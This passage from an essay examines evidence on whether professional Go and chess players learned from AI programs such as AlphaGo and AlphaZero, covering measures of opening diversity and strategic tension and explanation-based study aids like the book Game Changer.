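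The variety of these openings reached its lowest point in 2012 and rose moderately after AlphaGo. To measure how quickly players changed their openings, Beheim compared the distribution of openings in each period, P, with that of the period before, Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

JSD = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL is the same divergence that Schut and colleagues used to train their student network. If the two distributions are identical, the result is zero. It spiked in 2018 and then returned to the level from before AlphaGo. Beheim calls the disruption "modest" and "short-lived".

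This measure can spike briefly even if players never go back to their old openings. Suppose 80% of games begin with opening A and 20% with opening B. The next year, the shares change to 40% and 60%, and they stay there. The divergence is 0.12 bits in the year of the change and zero in every year afterwards.

Beheim's other results are better evidence that the effect was limited. He mapped games by their first 50 moves and found that no new clusters had appeared since AlphaGo and that the main families of openings had been stable since the middle of the 20th century. In one of the most popular families, players now choose from fewer continuations than they did before 2016.

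These findings are compatible with more novelty, because a game can begin with two very common moves and still contain an unprecedented one at move 20. Shin and colleagues would count that move as new, but it would hardly change Beheim's map.

### Memorised moves or better judgement?

Go players certainly learned some specific moves. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaZero, says that its Go-playing predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, discovered the standard corner sequences that people use, called joseki, and then moved on to variations that people didn't know. He says professionals now study these variations and that they have become "the new norms" in top competitions.

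People can adopt or abandon a sequence without understanding why. Beheim gives an example from 1996, before programs were superhuman. Go Seigen, one of the strongest Go players of the 20th century, criticised an eighth move that had become popular. It soon vanished from professional play, although players who used it had been winning a respectable share of their games. A program's low estimate of a move could have the same effect.

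Players' moves have also become more like those of the programs. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, researchers replayed human games from the past 300 years and checked how often an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero chose the same move. Agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such an algorithm became publicly available. The paper offers copying as a hypothesis, but agreement would also rise if players had become better at working out good moves themselves. The rise alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

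Novel moves cannot be copied from an earlier game, but a professional can find one with a program at home, memorise it and be the first to play it in public, so such moves may not show better judgement. Scientific American reports that, by Shin and colleagues' estimates, memorisation could not fully explain the better decisions and was "unlikely" to be behind the increase in novelty.

#### Leaving more of the board unsettled

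Memorised openings last a few dozen moves at most, so changes in judgement are easier to detect in the middle of the game. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call strategic tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when the fate of one area of the board depends on what happens in several others.

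They calculated it for each position in four steps:

1. KataGo, an open-source Go program, estimated which player would end up controlling each point on the board.
2. The researchers divided the position into groups of connected stones and contested empty zones.
3. They added a stone at a random empty point, had KataGo estimate control again, and repeated this many times. A pair of groups, or a group and a zone, received a strong link if their estimates tended to shift together or in opposite directions, especially if they were close to each other.
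4. They put the strengths of all the links in a matrix and calculated its largest eigenvalue, λ₁, which is the tension.

λ₁ rises when problems depend on each other, but stays the same when there are more separate problems. For example, if four groups form two separate pairs, and the link within each pair has strength 1, then λ₁ is 1, the same as for a single pair. If all four groups are linked to one another with strength 1, λ₁ is 3.

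Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves. This total was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has remained high. Since 2016, professionals have sustained nearly as much tension as Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. The researchers conclude that players have learned from programs to avoid simplifying the position too early.

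General improvement is an unlikely explanation, because in recent amateur games tension falls steadily from beginners, who get into many tangled local fights, to the highest ranks. Players also don't seem to have copied the programs' superficial habits. In tournaments between programs, consecutive moves are farther apart than in professional games and less often touch enemy stones, but since 2016 professionals' consecutive moves have become slightly closer together and touch enemy stones slightly more often.

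This account doesn't fit the timing, because the rise began eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues connect its beginning with early programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone. Those programs were much weaker than professionals, so professionals had little reason to imitate them. The internet may better explain the early part of the rise, since it let players from different countries compete and study together. A straight line through all 47 years accounts for 64% of the variation between periods, as one would expect from a gradual trend with several causes.

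Random moves produce more tension than professional play for most of the game, so high tension also doesn't prove good judgement. To identify tension that comes from skill, Cerioli and colleagues plotted the distance between consecutive moves against the number of captured stones. They found that modern professionals have become more like the programs on this plot. However, most of that change comes from a rise in captures, which could just mean that players fight more.

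In balanced positions, professionals make more mistakes as fights accumulate towards the end of the middlegame, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues take this as a sign that people have learned to enter complex positions but still handle them less well than programs do. One could test whether players' judgement has improved by checking whether they have made fewer mistakes since 2016 than before in positions with the same tension.

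### Explanations in words and questions to the program

The four grandmasters had to learn from moves alone, while *Game Changer* explained AlphaZero's ideas in words to a far larger audience. Regan told ChessBase India that ideas such as pushing the rook's pawns should be accessible to players of all strengths.

Short principles are easy to remember but can be misapplied. A club player told to "advance the rook's pawn" still has to work out when the advance will cramp the enemy king and when it will merely lose a pawn. Carlsen could judge this from experience, and his team could check it with engines. The annotated games in the book probably help weaker players more than the names of the themes do, because the games show positions in which the idea worked.

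Examples also leave questions unanswered, above all why the natural move would be worse. Schut and colleagues propose letting players test their own moves against AlphaZero, which would help answer such questions. Sadler and Regan had already done something similar by having DeepMind's staff run the positions they wanted to test. Any player can do this with an ordinary engine by entering a move and looking at the reply. Sadler and Regan write that professionals use engines for all their analysis before and after games, and often switch engines to suit the type of position.

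An engine gives a line of moves and a score, but the player still has to work out which feature of the position made the difference and where else it would apply. In *Game Changer*, grandmaster Matthew Sadler worked this out for readers. He later did the same with games from a computer chess championship in another book for New In Chess. He had no access to the inside of a network for either book.

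Dialogue with a language model might replace part of this work if the model's explanations were reliable. A prediction test like the one in the 2025 paper on "agentic interpretability" could measure how much the explanations help. For the rook's pawn, researchers could mix positions in which AlphaZero advances it with similar ones in which it doesn't, and ask players to tell them apart. Players could take the test after spending the same length of time reading the chapter, studying the games without commentary or questioning an engine. The results would show whether explanations and questions teach players more than examples alone. Carlsen's games and the records of professional Go can't show this.
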